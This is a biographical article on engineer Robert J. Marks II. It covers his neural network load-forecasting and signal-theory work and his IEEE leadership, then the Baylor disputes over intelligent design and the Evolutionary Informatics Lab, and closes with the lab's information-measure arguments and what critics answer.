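# Robert J. Marks II: career and public work, from neural networks engineering to the Walter Bradley Center

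## What did Marks do as an engineer before he moved to Baylor?

Robert J. Marks II (born 1950 in West Virginia) is an American electrical engineer. His best-known technical work concerns signals and artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units whose connection strengths are adjusted during training on examples. He also helped build the neural network organisations of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional society in the field. People outside engineering are more likely to know him from arguments over intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life. Mainstream science rejects that claim. Its main promoter is the Discovery Institute, a think tank in Seattle. Since 2018 Marks has directed the institute's centre on artificial intelligence, where he argues that some human abilities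 lie beyond any computer. Admirers often cite his engineering record in these disputes, and the record is solid, though some of their claims about it are inflated.

### Training and the Seattle years

*Curriculum Vitae* (Marks, 2025) lists a bachelor's degree in engineering (1972) and a master's in electrical engineering (1973), both from the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology in Terre Haute, Indiana. He then spent about a year as a reliability engineer at a naval weapons depot. He was also a disc jockey at a Terre Haute radio station for the first half of the 1970s. He earned his doctorate from Texas Tech University in 1977.

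Marks's doctoral work was on optical processing, or computing with light. If laser light passes through a transparency and then a lens, the pattern in the lens's focal plane is the Fourier transform of the image, its breakdown into coarse and fine spatial frequencies. The lens in effect does a long calculation at once. The simplest systems of this kind treat every point of an image alike, but Marks worked on "space-variant" systems, which treat each point according to its position in the image.

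He went from Texas to the University of Washington in Seattle. His CV dates the appointment from 1978, but a biographical note in a 1991 paper gives December 1977, which is the better date because the note is more exact and was written closer to the event. According to the CV, the only source for his ranks, he was an assistant professor from 1978, an associate professor from 1982, and a full professor from 1987 until he left for Baylor University in 2003.

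### Forecasting electricity demand

Marks's most cited neural network result is a method for forecasting electricity demand, described in *Electric Load Forecasting Using An Artificial Neural Network* (Park, El-Sharkawi and colleagues, 1991). He was the third of five authors, and a local utility, Puget Sound Power and Light, provided data and money for the work.

A utility has to estimate how much electricity its customers will want tomorrow so that it can keep enough generating capacity ready and arrange trades with neighbouring utilities. In the late 1980s, forecasters mostly used one of two methods. One was to extrapolate the daily and weekly patterns in past demand, which works badly when the weather changes. The other was to fit a formula linking demand to temperature, but forecasters had to assume its shape in advance, usually a set of straight lines. A neural network can use both recent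 demand and temperature, and nobody has to specify the shape of the relationship beforehand.

Park and colleagues had hourly temperatures and loads for the Seattle and Tacoma area from 1 November 1988 to 30 January 1989. They kept to ordinary weekdays and held back five test sets of six days each, which the network did not see during training. For the forecast one hour ahead, six numbers went in:

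- the hour of the day
- the load one hour earlier and two hours earlier
- the temperature one hour earlier and two hours earlier
- the predicted temperature for the hour in question.

These fed ten "hidden" units, so called because they sit between the input and the output. The hidden units fed a single output unit, whose value was the forecast load. Two smaller networks, each with five hidden units, forecast a day's peak load and total load from that day's average, highest and lowest temperatures.

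Each hidden or output unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the results to get a sum *x*, and passes on 1/(1 + e^−x), a value between 0 and 1. Training means finding good weights. The weights start out wrong, so the output *O* differs from the true value *t*. The procedure, error back-propagation, measures the squared difference and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. For a weight on a connection from unit *i* into the output unit, the change is

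Δw = ε · δ · Oᵢ, with δ = (t − O) · O · (1 − O)

where ε sets the size of the step and Oᵢ is the value that unit *i* sent. A hidden unit has no true value to compare itself with. Its δ comes from the output unit's δ, multiplied by the weight between the two and by the hidden unit's own O · (1 − O), and in this sense the error travels backwards. Park and colleagues also added a "momentum" term, a fraction of the previous change, to speed things up. Training took three to seven hours on a Sun workstation. Once trained, the network needed 3 to 10 milliseconds for a forecast.

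The average error, as a percentage of the actual load, was 2.04% for the daily peak, 1.68% for the daily total and 1.40% for the load an hour ahead. But an hour's notice is not what a utility mainly needs. Puget made its forecasts 16 to 40 hours ahead, and the comparison with its own method was possible at three lead times:

| Hours ahead | Neural network, average error | Utility's method, average error |
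| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 2.79% | 2.72% |
| 21 | 2.65% | 6.44% |
| 24 | 2.06% | 4.22% |

Compared with the utility's forecasts, the network halved the error at 24 hours, cut it by more than half at 21, and had no advantage at 18. It did this without the cloud cover and humidity readings that the utility used. The network's error was lower at 24 hours than at 18, probably because demand at a given hour resembles demand at the same hour the day before.

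These good numbers come from very little data, because the comparison used only one of the five test sets, which covered six weekdays of one winter in a mild climate. Park and colleagues chose the size of each network by trying several and keeping the most accurate. If they judged accuracy on the test days, the errors would be somewhat too low. They also warned that the network only interpolates, so it will do badly on a day unlike any in its training data. It already had trouble with Mondays and the holiday season. In a published exchange with a reader, two of Park's coauthors, Mohamed El-Sharkawi and Mark Damborg, called the work "preliminary" and listed what a usable system would still have to handle, including cold snaps.

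A harder test followed within months. Puget ran a forecasting contest among several systems, including commercial programs written for the Pacific Northwest. El-Sharkawi, Oh and colleagues entered new versions of the network, which they described in *Short Term Electric Load Forecasting Using An Adaptively Trained Layered Perceptron* (1991). They had first chosen the inputs by common sense, but their forecasts stopped improving, so they asked experienced forecasters what to include. The advice led to inputs such as the squared difference between the forecast temperature and 60 degrees (since people use power both to heat and to cool) and the highest and lowest temperatures of the past week. They trained 24 networks on these inputs, one for each hour of the day, and the networks did about as well as the best commercial systems. This finding is more modest than "half the error" but probably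 more reliable, since the competition was stronger. One co-author worked for Puget, which also paid for the study. The team again expected the networks to have trouble in extreme weather, as they thought every existing method did.

In *Baylor Professor Recognized as Pioneer in Neural Networks*, a university news item, Marks said his team was "the first to suggest" that power companies could use neural networks to estimate the next day's demand (Brooks, 2007). This seems fair, or close to it. The team submitted its first paper on the idea in August 1989, and at least some later papers by other groups also treat that paper as the first.

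A 2010 web list of "brilliant Christian professors", which Marks reproduces in his CV, includes the larger claim that "all major North American utilities deliver energy using his work on neural networks." One check is the system that utilities adopted. Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and colleagues (1997), in *ANNSTLF*, described a neural network forecaster that 32 utilities in the United States and Canada were using, and Khotanzad, Afkhami-Rohani and Maratukulam (1998), in *ANNSTLF*, put the number at 35. So neural network forecasting had spread through the industry within seven or eight years of the Seattle paper.

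But ANNSTLF was not Marks's system. Its lead developer, Alireza Khotanzad, was at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, and neither Marks nor anyone else in the Seattle group was among the authors. Both systems used layered networks trained by back-propagation, but that method was widely known by then and Marks had not invented it. ANNSTLF combined several such networks, produced its own hourly temperature and humidity forecasts, and kept adjusting its weights while in use. And 32 or 35 utilities is far fewer than "all major" ones. The figures support the claim that Marks and his colleagues were early with an application that many utilities later adopted, mostly through other people's software.

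At the time, researchers also had not settled whether the networks were better than the alternatives. Hippert, Pedreira and Souza (2001), in *Neural networks for short-term load forecasting*, reviewed papers from 1991 to 1999 because some researchers still doubted that anyone had systematically shown an advantage. Marks told Brooks in 2007, without giving a count, that nearly every power company in the world used neural networks for these forecasts. He may have been right about the trend.

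### Speech and signals

Before the power work, Marks had joined Toshiteru Homma and Les Atlas, also at Washington, on a network for recognising speech sounds. An ordinary unit has one weight per input, so it can respond to a fixed pattern but not to one that unfolds over time. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Spatio-Temporal Bipolar Patterns* (1988), they replaced each weight with a short sequence of weights spread over time, and replaced multiplication with convolution. The unit slides its sequence along the incoming signal, multiplying and adding at every moment, and its output peaks when the latest stretch of signal resembles the stored sequence.

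They tried the network on 30 phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. The three built these from published tables of the frequencies in each sound, rather than from recordings, and represented them as patterns of +1 and −1 across 100 frequency channels. The test was a sequence of 32 phonemes corresponding to someone reading out the digits. The better of two versions recognised all 32, and did so again with one false alarm after random noise had flipped a fifth of the values. The simpler version missed one phoneme in the clean run and three in the noisy one. The test is a convincing demonstration that the mathematics works, but it doesn't show how well the network would have recognised a real voice, where the same phoneme varies from speaker to speaker and from word to word.

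Convolution later became the central operation in the image-recognition networks of deep learning, and Marks was one of a number of people working on its use in neural networks at the same time. Homma and colleagues pointed out that others had already used convolution in models of neural networks, and that part of a speech system by David Tank and John Hopfield resembled one of their two versions. In October 1987, Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1987) reported a similar approach to the same problem in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*. Their network used back-propagation to learn which features of the sound mattered, wherever in time they occurred, while the Seattle group calculated its filters directly from the 30 model patterns.

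His more distinctive contributions are probably in signal theory, where several results carry his name, including the Cheung–Marks theorem and the Zhao–Atlas–Marks distribution. Marks lists the papers behind these two in *Publications*.

The Cheung–Marks theorem comes from "Ill-posed sampling theorems", a 1985 paper by Marks and K. F. Cheung. The classical sampling theorem guarantees that if a signal contains no frequency above some limit, samples taken at twice that limit determine it completely. Later generalisations allow other kinds of sample, such as the signal's slope at some moments instead of its height. In theory these also determine the signal, but Cheung and Marks showed that some of them are useless in practice, because even the smallest amount of noise in the samples can produce an unlimited error in the reconstruction.

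Suppose, for example, that one sample per second is just enough for the signal, and that the samples alternate between the height at every even second and the slope at every odd second. Now consider a sine wave that starts from zero and has a period of four seconds, which puts its frequency well below the limit. Its height is zero at every even second, and its slope is zero at every odd second because the wave is then at a peak or a trough. Every sample is therefore zero, so the samples don't reveal the wave. Signals close to this wave produce samples close to zero, which the reconstruction has to amplify enormously, along with the noise. Measuring both the height and the slope at the even seconds avoids the problem with the same number of samples.

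The Zhao–Atlas–Marks distribution, from Marks's 1990 paper with Yunxin Zhao and Atlas, shows which frequencies are present in a signal at each moment. The simplest method cuts the signal into short slices and finds the frequencies in each one, but short slices blur the frequencies and long slices blur the timing. A family of sharper methods multiplies the signal by shifted copies of itself, but two real tones then produce a spurious third tone between them. Zhao, Atlas and Marks suppressed much of the spurious part by averaging the products with a weighting that is nonzero only inside a cone-shaped region of time and shift size. Standard signal-processing packages, including a MATLAB toolbox and National Instruments' LabVIEW, have included the method, which is better evidence of use than any of the web lists in the CV.

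Marks also worked on detecting short circuits in the rotors of running generators and on locating the radioactive seeds that doctors implant to treat prostate cancer. The American Brachytherapy Society gave an award in 2001 for work in that field. He founded or co-founded two companies, including Financial Neural Networks. He also co-founded the Christian Faculty Fellowship at Washington, a role listed in the biographical note to the load forecasting paper.

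### Building the IEEE's neural network bodies

Much of the organisational history comes from Marks's own chronicle, *IEEE Computational Intelligence Society Roots* (2010). He writes that the IEEE got into neural networks partly by accident. In 1987 two enthusiasts, Robert Hecht-Nielsen and Bart Kosko, persuaded the IEEE's San Diego section to sponsor an international conference on the subject. Local sections had no right to do that, so the IEEE's central office for technical activities set up a Neural Networks Committee to make the event legitimate. At the conference the new committee elected Marks its secretary.

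In November 1988 the committee's chair, Troy Nagle, asked Marks to lead a group of four that would propose a journal. When Nagle had to give up the chair for a higher IEEE post, Marks took over temporarily. The IEEE approved the proposal in February 1989, and the first issue of the *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* came out in March 1990, with ten papers chosen from 35 submissions. Its first editor was Herb Rauch of Lockheed, who had also been in the group that proposed it.

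Meanwhile the committee had become the IEEE Neural Networks Council on 1 January 1990, with Marks as its first president. An IEEE committee could usually either hold conferences or publish a journal, but a council could do both, had a vote on the IEEE's technical board, and could nominate people for the rank of Fellow. Marks was president for 1990 and 1991, the longest the Council's constitution allowed. Under him the Council started a lecture programme (Marks was one of the first ten lecturers) and approved a second journal, on fuzzy systems. It also voted to end its joint conferences with the rival International Neural Network Society over breaches of their agreement, though the two organisations later reconciled.

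By the end of the term, Marks thought the argument over neural networks was finished. In *Message from President*, Marks (1991) wrote to delegates at a conference in Singapore that neural networks "are here to stay", citing applications in commodity trading and power control. He was also hopeful about genetic algorithms, which search for good designs by varying and selecting candidates, but cautioned that their biological vocabulary relates "only loosely" to biology.

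He became the journal's third editor-in-chief in 1992 and, according to the CV, stayed until 1997. The position gave him real influence in a young field, because an editor-in-chief decides which submissions go to reviewers, chooses the associate editors who handle them, and makes the final decision on what to publish. In his first year, the journal went from four issues a year to six, and its page budget rose from 640 to 960 pages.

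In 1991 the Council also added fuzzy systems, which reason with degrees of truth, and evolutionary methods to its field. In 1992 it tried to rename itself the Intelligent Systems Council, but the technical board refused. Marks says "computational intelligence" came into use in 1994 as an umbrella term for neural networks, fuzzy systems and evolutionary methods. The Council's successor has been the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society since 2003. Marks co-edited *Computational Intelligence: Imitating Life* with Jacek Zurada and C. J. Robinson in 1994. He and Russell Reed wrote his other main book on the subject from these years, *Neural Smithing* (1999), which is about how to train layered networks like those he had used for load forecasting.

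Marks was recognised mostly by the community he had helped to organise. The IEEE made him a Fellow "For leadership and contributions to the field of neural networks." The rank is among the highest for IEEE members, and IEEE Communications Society's *IEEE Fellows Elevated as of 1 January 1994* describes it as recognising "technical, educational, and leadership achievements". Marks seems to have been elected in the same class, since a newsletter notice by the IEEE (1993) names him alongside an engineer on the Communications Society's list. The notice also independently confirms his presidency and editorship. It adds that the Council's own awards committee evaluated the nomination, about two years after Marks had stepped down as the Council's president, but this was normal procedure and not a sign of favouritism. The citation puts "leadership" first, and that appears to be what he was best known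 for.

Sources give different dates for the last of these honours. The CV lists a "Pioneer in Neural Network Award" from the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in 2006. Brooks wrote in October 2007 that Marks and eight others received the recognition at "this year's conference" in Orlando. The 2007 date is probably right, since it comes from a news item written at the time. Neither the CV nor Brooks identifies the honour as the IEEE's own Neural Networks Pioneer Award, which the Council had set up during Marks's presidency.

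## Why did Marks move to Baylor, and why did the university take down the lab's website?

In 2003, after about 25 years in Seattle, Marks moved to Baylor University, a Baptist institution in Waco, Texas. He was already a Distinguished Professor that October, when *NASA Recognizes Baylor Engineer For Innovative Technology* (Long, 2003) reported an award for his work on wireless networks.

"I came to Baylor because of 2012," Marks told Tirrito (2010) in *Baylor professor ranked among most brilliant*, referring to Baylor 2012, the university's ten-year plan. Bergin (2007) gave the same reason in *Crisis averted*, an article for the Christian news magazine WORLD. Both accounts date from years after the move, but the reason is easy to believe because Marks had co-founded a Christian faculty group at Washington.

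Baylor's regents approved the plan unanimously in September 2001. It committed the university to entering "the top tier of American universities" within a decade "while reaffirming and deepening its distinctive Christian mission". Many American universities with Christian founders had become secular as they gained prestige, but the planners rejected the idea that a university had to choose between prestige and faith. They wanted more research and at least 20 doctoral programmes instead of 14. They also wanted to recruit "highly esteemed senior faculty who embrace the Christian faith", a description that fitted Marks closely. Baylor meant to concentrate its money on religion and ethics, the environment, and the health sciences rather than on engineering, though the plan did include better engineering laboratories.

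The two halves of the plan could conflict over intelligent design. A university's research reputation depends on the opinion of other scientists, nearly all of whom reject intelligent design. But supporters of intelligent design could reasonably expect a Christian university to listen to them. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski, a leading proponent, told the student newspaper, The Baylor Lariat (2006), that according to the 2012 vision Baylor was a place where "these ideas can be freely discussed".

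### The Polanyi Center

Dembski had reason to complain, because he had already been at the centre of one fight over intelligent design at Baylor. In October 1999 the university's president, Robert Sloan, opened the Michael Polanyi Center with Dembski as director. It was the first intelligent design centre at a research university. Many professors learned of it only when it held a large conference in April 2000, and the faculty senate then voted to ask Sloan to dissolve it. Christianity Today's *Design Interference* (2000) gives the vote as 26 to 2, with one abstention.

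A writer in the newsletter of the Baylor Faculty Senate (2000) had no objection to Dembski defending his theory at a public forum. The complaint was that Sloan had created a centre "with a particular agenda" without consulting the people it affected. Science professors also objected to the subject itself. According to the National Center for Science Education's *Baylor's Polanyi Center in Turmoil* (2000), they saw the centre's work as thinly veiled creation science. (The National Center for Science Education defends the teaching of evolution, so it was not neutral.)

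Sloan refused to close the centre but appointed a committee of eight academics to review it. The university's announcement, *Baylor Releases Polanyi Center Committee Report* (Brumley, 2000), reports that the committee considered the centre's work on science and religion important, though sometimes controversial. The committee recommended dropping the Polanyi name, moving the work into Baylor's existing Institute for Faith and Learning, and adding a faculty advisory committee. Dembski took this as a victory and announced by e-mail that the centre's opponents had "met their Waterloo". Baylor removed him as director the next day, 19 October 2000, but he stayed on as a research professor until 2005. Part of the centre continued for a few years under other names, although reporters usually write that Baylor disbanded it in 2000.

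### Dembski's return and removal

Marks and Dembski began working together in 2005 on how much information an evolutionary search needs to succeed. In 2006 Marks brought Dembski back to Baylor as a part-time researcher. The best account of what followed is *BU had role in Dembski return* by Briggs and Maalouf (2007), because these student journalists at the Lariat had obtained many of the e-mails and letters.

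The money came from the LifeWorks Foundation, which Brendan Dixon, a Microsoft millionaire, ran with his wife. In 2006 the foundation also gave $700,000 to the Discovery Institute, though Dixon said he was not affiliated with the institute. On 28 April 2006 Baylor's new president, John Lilley, signed a letter asking LifeWorks for $15,000 to fund a postdoctoral researcher. The letter did not name the researcher, but the attached proposal named Dembski and included his CV. LifeWorks sent $30,000, and in June Lilley wrote to thank Dixon.

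Lori Fogleman, Baylor's director of media relations, later said that the proposal "did not go through the proper academic channels". Research grants normally needed approval from the department chair, the dean and the provost, but this one had gone through the fundraising office as a gift. Marks had sent the proposal to the research grants office and told the staff they could decide who should submit it, and they passed it to the fundraising office.

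The dean of engineering, Ben Kelley, heard about a new researcher on 1 October, when Marks asked for office space. Marks told him the same day that the grant was for Dembski, and three weeks later Kelley's assistant asked for a photograph of Dembski for the school's website. Dembski moved into his office in November. On 1 December Kelley wrote to Marks that "a serious situation is arising concerning your post-doc." Within a week Kelley had decided to return the grant, and on 8 December he ended Dembski's appointment.

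Dembski gives his own version in a blog post by O'Leary (2007), *Backgrounder to Robert Marks's lab shutdown*. He says that Kelley called him a "liability" and would not say who had complained. Marks offered to put the grant through the process again, but Kelley refused. Baylor then cited a rule against postdoctoral researchers holding full-time jobs elsewhere. Dembski had such a job at a Baptist seminary in Fort Worth. He says that he could not find the rule in Baylor's personnel policies, and that Baylor returned the entire grant.

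The procedural explanation looks weak. Baylor's own staff had chosen the route, the paperwork named Dembski, and the dean had known about him for two months. If the routing had been the real problem, Baylor could have accepted Marks's offer to redo it.

But Marks had not been entirely open either. On the day Dembski lost the post, Marks wrote to the provost, Randall O'Brien, and others that his collaboration with Dembski "was stealth until others made it visible." Donald Schmeltekopf, a former provost, told Briggs and Maalouf that, given Dembski's history at Baylor, he would have made sure the administration knew. Marks must have known that Dembski's name would cause trouble. He hoped eventually to raise enough money for a permanent, full-time position for Dembski.

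### The website

Relations between Marks and the dean got worse over the next few months. In May 2007 Marks applied for money from a programme funded by the John Templeton Foundation. Kelley worried that some people might link the proposal to intelligent design, and Marks replied that it "DEFINITELY has ID implications." Baylor withdrew the proposal, again citing procedure, but according to Fogleman the university approved it after it went through the normal steps. In June Marks sent Lilley and O'Brien copies of *Darwin's Black Box*, the biochemist Michael Behe's book arguing for intelligent design.

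After a meeting on 9 July, Kelley wrote in reply that most mainstream scientists and engineers had dismissed intelligent design, and that people at Baylor could suffer if the university seemed to be "pursuing or advocating 'bogus' science". He wanted Marks to spend most of his research time on traditional electrical and computer engineering, which was why Baylor had hired him. O'Brien backed the dean and told Marks that the concerns were "strong ones in high quarters".

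By then Marks had put up a website on Baylor's server for what he called the Evolutionary Informatics Lab. The site included papers by him and Dembski. On 20 July the Discovery Institute posted a podcast in which its employee Casey Luskin interviewed Marks about the lab. A week later Kelley told Marks that he had received "several concerned messages" about the interview and the site, and asked him to "disconnect this web site immediately". Marks hired a lawyer, John Gilmore. In early August, with a meeting already planned, Kelley had the site removed.

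The two sides met for two hours on 9 August. According to Bergin, Kelley agreed that Marks could work on the lab in his own time and restore its website, with a disclaimer that any research supporting intelligent design did not represent the university's position. Marks called the matter "wonderfully resolved".

It was not. WORLD's *Not so fast* lists further conditions that Baylor's general counsel, Charles Beckenhauer, sent on 21 August. Marks was to delete the lab's name from the top of every page, remove the name of a graduate student who was helping him, and add a 108-word statement to every page. Gilmore thought this excessive. Beckenhauer replied that the meeting had not produced "a final agreement of any kind", but O'Brien, also a Baylor official, told the magazine that there was an agreement and that Marks had failed to honour it.

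By early September the site was on an outside server, and national publications were covering the dispute, including The Chronicle of Higher Education in *Baylor U. Removes a Web Page Associated With Intelligent Design*. The site never returned to Baylor's server. In April 2010, in *Baylor faculty member named one of '20 Most Brilliant Christian Professors'*, Woods quoted Fogleman as saying the university had "no plans" to restore it.

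### Was it about procedure or content?

Baylor said publicly that the subject of the site did not matter. John Barry, a vice president, told St. Amant (2007), in *New intelligent design conflict hits BU*, that professors could post research on Baylor's server if they had the backing of their department, school or dean, or if they worked independently and labeled the work as independent. Marks had done neither. Barry also told Woods (2007), in *Web site sparks new intelligent design battle at BU*, that Baylor would have treated an English or history professor the same way.

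There was some basis for this. Gilmore claimed that Marks had never presented the work as Baylor's. But a commenter on Woods's article pointed to a description of the lab that Dembski had copied from the site onto his blog. One sentence in it began with "Baylor University's Evolutionary Informatics Laboratory", which would have led anyone reading it to assume that the lab was part of the university.

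Gilmore argued that Baylor had discriminated against a viewpoint and violated academic freedom. In *Intelligent Design & Academic Freedom* (2007), he stressed that the dean had acted on anonymous complaints without first letting Marks respond. Dembski said he had found at least five other labs or groups at Baylor whose pages carried no disclaimer. Barry replied that, as far as he knew, those were part of approved academic programmes. Because Baylor is a private university, the constitutional protection of free speech doesn't bind it as it would a state university, so the case rested mainly on academic custom and on what Baylor had promised its professors.

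Fogleman's statements to The Daily Orange, a student newspaper, did not help the university's case. She said "It's not about the content of the Web site", but later in the interview said "This is simply about the content of the Web site" (*Baylor forces professor to shut down site*, 2007). The second remark may have been a slip. Kelley's e-mails are better evidence. In July he was worried about Baylor's reputation, and the passage of his removal request that Dembski made public mentioned complaints about intelligent design but not disclaimers or the use of Baylor's name.

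So the site's content probably prompted Baylor to act, and the labelling rule gave it a defensible reason. A dean probably wouldn't have taken down an unlabelled site about power grids a week or so after asking for its removal. But a labelling rule is reasonable, and Baylor didn't forbid the research. Marks kept working with Dembski and publishing the results. He lost the use of Baylor's server, the appearance of the university's support, and a collaborator on campus.

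### *Expelled*

The affair reached a much larger audience through *Expelled: No Intelligence Allowed*, a 2008 documentary presented by the actor and writer Ben Stein. Its thesis is that universities punish scientists who question evolution, and Marks was one of its examples. On camera, Marks said it was jaw-dropping that the site had been singled out, let alone shut down, but he also acknowledged that Baylor was in a difficult position. Lilley's office had turned down a request from the filmmakers.

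Most reviewers outside the religious and conservative press disliked the film. They said it explained neither evolution nor intelligent design and left out facts that complicated its stories of persecution. They objected most strongly to its attempt to link Darwin's ideas to the Holocaust, and the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, also condemned that attempt. Several scientists who appeared in the film, including the biologist Richard Dawkins, said the producers had misled them about what kind of film it was.

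The film's title doesn't fit Marks well, since Baylor did not expel him. He had tenure and kept his professorship. On 4 October 2007, while the lawyers were still arguing, the university published Brooks's news item celebrating him as a pioneer of neural networks. The title fits Dembski better, because he did lose a job.

### Engineering work at Baylor

Marks's engineering research continued throughout. The 2003 award that Long reported was for a paper on broadcasting through a wireless network with as little power as possible. A radio transmission reaches every receiver within range, so one strong signal can replace several weak ones, but the power needed rises steeply with distance. The problem is to choose which stations relay a message, and how strongly, so that it reaches every station with the least total power.

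Marks also worked on swarm intelligence, in which many simple units follow local rules and produce useful behaviour as a group. Baylor University's *Baylor Professor Named Chapter Chair of Computational Intelligence Society* describes work with NASA to apply it to wireless sonar arrays. He and his Baylor colleague Russ Duren put swarm methods and neural networks onto electronic chips, and he and Ian Gravagne modelled how swarms behave.

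His later engineering work has mostly been on radar and microwave circuits, much of it with Charles Baylis, another Baylor engineer. Radars and mobile phone networks compete for the same radio frequencies. When a radar moves to a free frequency, its amplifier may no longer suit the circuit it feeds, and the radar then wastes power or leaks signal into neighbouring channels. Baylis, Marks and their students worked on transmitters that search for a better setting while operating.

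They also extended the Smith chart, a standard circular diagram on which engineers plot impedance, a circuit's opposition to an alternating current, to find the best load for an amplifier. The best load also depends on other quantities, such as the signal's bandwidth, which a flat chart can't show. The Baylor team added one of these as a vertical axis, turning the circle into a cylinder called the Smith Tube. Keysight, a large maker of electronic test equipment, has included it in its circuit design software.

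Marks was still publishing on these subjects in 2025, and in April of that year Baylor gave him its "Innovation to Impact" medal. Baylor's engineering directory still listed him as a Distinguished Professor in July 2026.

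## What did the Evolutionary Informatics Lab claim, and what do critics answer?

In the papers on the website that Baylor took down, Dembski and Marks tried to measure how much information a search needs about its target. They argued that evolution also needs such information and can't create it. Dembski and Marks use the name Evolutionary Informatics Lab for their joint work, not for a physical laboratory. Their most frequent co-author is Winston Ewert, who earned a doctorate at Baylor under Marks.

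### Putting a number on a hint

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, set out the basic measure. The paper appeared in the *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*, a mainstream engineering journal. Suppose that a blind search, which picks possibilities at random, succeeds with probability *p*, and that a search with some help succeeds with probability *q*. Dembski and Marks define three quantities, in bits:

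- endogenous information, −log₂ *p*, is the difficulty of the problem for a blind search
- exogenous information, −log₂ *q*, is the difficulty that remains with the help
- active information, log₂(*q*/*p*), is the difference between the two.

A lock has 1,000 combinations, and a guesser gets one try. A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/1,000, so the endogenous information is log₂ 1,000, or about 9.97 bits. A hint that narrows the possibilities to 10 leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The hint therefore provides the difference, log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits.

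Their example is opening a lock with five wheels, each numbered 0 to 9, in eight tries. Doing so blindly is a 13.6-bit problem. A hint that every digit is even leaves 8.61 bits, so it provides 5 bits, one for each wheel, because it halves the possibilities on each. If the hint is false and the digits are all odd, *q* falls to zero and the active information is minus infinity.

Making more random guesses also increases active information. As long as success remains unlikely, two guesses have one more bit than a single guess, and 1,024 guesses have ten more. A positive score therefore means that a search did better than the baseline, but it doesn't explain why or imply that anyone knew anything about the target.

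### No free lunch

Dembski and Marks combined this measure with the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under these theorems, all search methods that never test the same candidate twice, including blind search, perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems.

For example, suppose each of three boxes may or may not hold a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. If you open the first box and find a coin, four arrangements remain, and the second and third boxes each hold a coin in two of them. You have learned nothing about where to look next, and the same is true however many boxes there are. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (2006), compared the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck lying face down, where no order of turning over the cards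 is better than any other.

Clever methods still work in practice because real problems usually have some pattern that a method can exploit. Dembski and Marks agree that evolutionary algorithms "perform well on a wide spectrum of problems", but they credit the programmer for building knowledge of the problem into the method.

### The search for a search

If a good search needs information, someone or something has to supply it. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) treated choosing a search as itself a search and asked how hard that choice was.

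They represent a search as a list of probabilities, one for each possibility. For the lock with 1,000 combinations, blind search gives each combination a probability of 1/1,000, while the search with the hint gives ten combinations 1/10 each and the rest zero. If the list itself is picked at random from all possible lists, the right combination still has an average probability of 1/1,000, because the lists as a whole aren't weighted towards any combination. So at most one list in 100 can give it a probability of 1/10 or more, or the average would be higher. Finding such a list by luck therefore takes at least log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, of information, the same amount the hint provided. This is the "conservation of information", meaning that a random choice among searches can't, on average, improve on blind search.

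Their new result was that a good search is usually far harder to find. With *K* possibilities and one right answer, the fraction of lists that give the answer a probability of at least *q* is (1 − *q*)^(*K* − 1). For the lock, where *K* is 1,000 and *q* is 0.1, this is 0.9 to the power 999, or about 152 bits. Finding a good search by chance would be about 15 times as hard, in bits, as guessing the combination. Looking for a method of choosing searches only moves the problem up another level.

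### Weasel

The lab applied these ideas to well-known computer simulations of evolution. The simplest is Weasel, which the biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how much faster cumulative selection is than pure chance. It starts with 28 random characters and ends with a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL.

With 26 letters and a space, there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible phrases, so the endogenous information is about 133 bits. Dembski and Marks model Weasel as a "partitioned search", which guesses all 28 characters, keeps the correct ones and guesses again at the rest. The probability of having the whole phrase after *Q* rounds is

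*q* = (1 − (26/27)^*Q*)^28

because a character has a 26/27 chance of being wrong in any one round, and all 28 have to come right. After 100 rounds *q* is about 52%. A hundred blind guesses at the whole phrase would succeed about once in 10³⁸ attempts, so the active information is about 126 bits. The geneticist Joe Felsenstein (2009), in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else*, gave a similar figure, about 124 bits, from the number of tries needed: 728 against 10⁴⁰.

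Dawkins's program, as he described it, makes copies with random errors and keeps the copy closest to the target, so correct letters aren't locked in place and can be lost again. But it still compares every copy with a phrase the programmer typed in. Dembski and Marks liken such comparisons to telling a child "warmer" or "colder" in a game of finding a hidden object, and they are right about Weasel. Dawkins himself warned that the program was misleading because it has a distant target and evolution doesn't.

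Avida is a harder case because it contains no finished solution to copy. In this simulation, small computer programs copy themselves, compete and can evolve the ability to do logical operations. Avida rewards simpler operations that can lead to harder ones, and Ewert, Dembski and Marks argued that these rewards supply the active information. Intermediate steps don't always help much. In a toy example from the 2009 paper, a search for a 36-character phrase, a 171-bit problem, saved 29 bits by going through two shorter phrases but 50 bits when it skipped the second one. Still, partial abilities are often useful to living things too, so rewarding them may be realistic.

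### From the theorems to a designer

The 2009 paper doesn't mention intelligent design. In it, Dembski and Marks conclude that nobody should describe evolutionary algorithms as creating new information. They also conclude that researchers should report how hard their problem is and how much information they put into the search. An engineer who accepts Darwinian evolution could follow both recommendations.

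In public they drew a much larger conclusion. In *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, Dembski (2009) presented the paper as support for intelligent design and predicted that critics would deny it. On its website, the lab described a regress in which each source of information needs an earlier one, and concluded that there had to be "an ultimate information source qua intelligent designer".

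The theorems support that conclusion only if one also assumes that evolution is a search in the relevant sense, that nature's way of searching needs explaining as though it were a random draw from all possible ways, and that only an intelligence could have improved the odds. Critics have mostly disputed these assumptions rather than the theorems. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), Felsenstein, writing for himself and the computer scientist Tom English, said explicitly that they did not dispute the mathematics. Dembski and Marks cite English's 1999 "Law of Conservation of Information" as a forerunner of their work.

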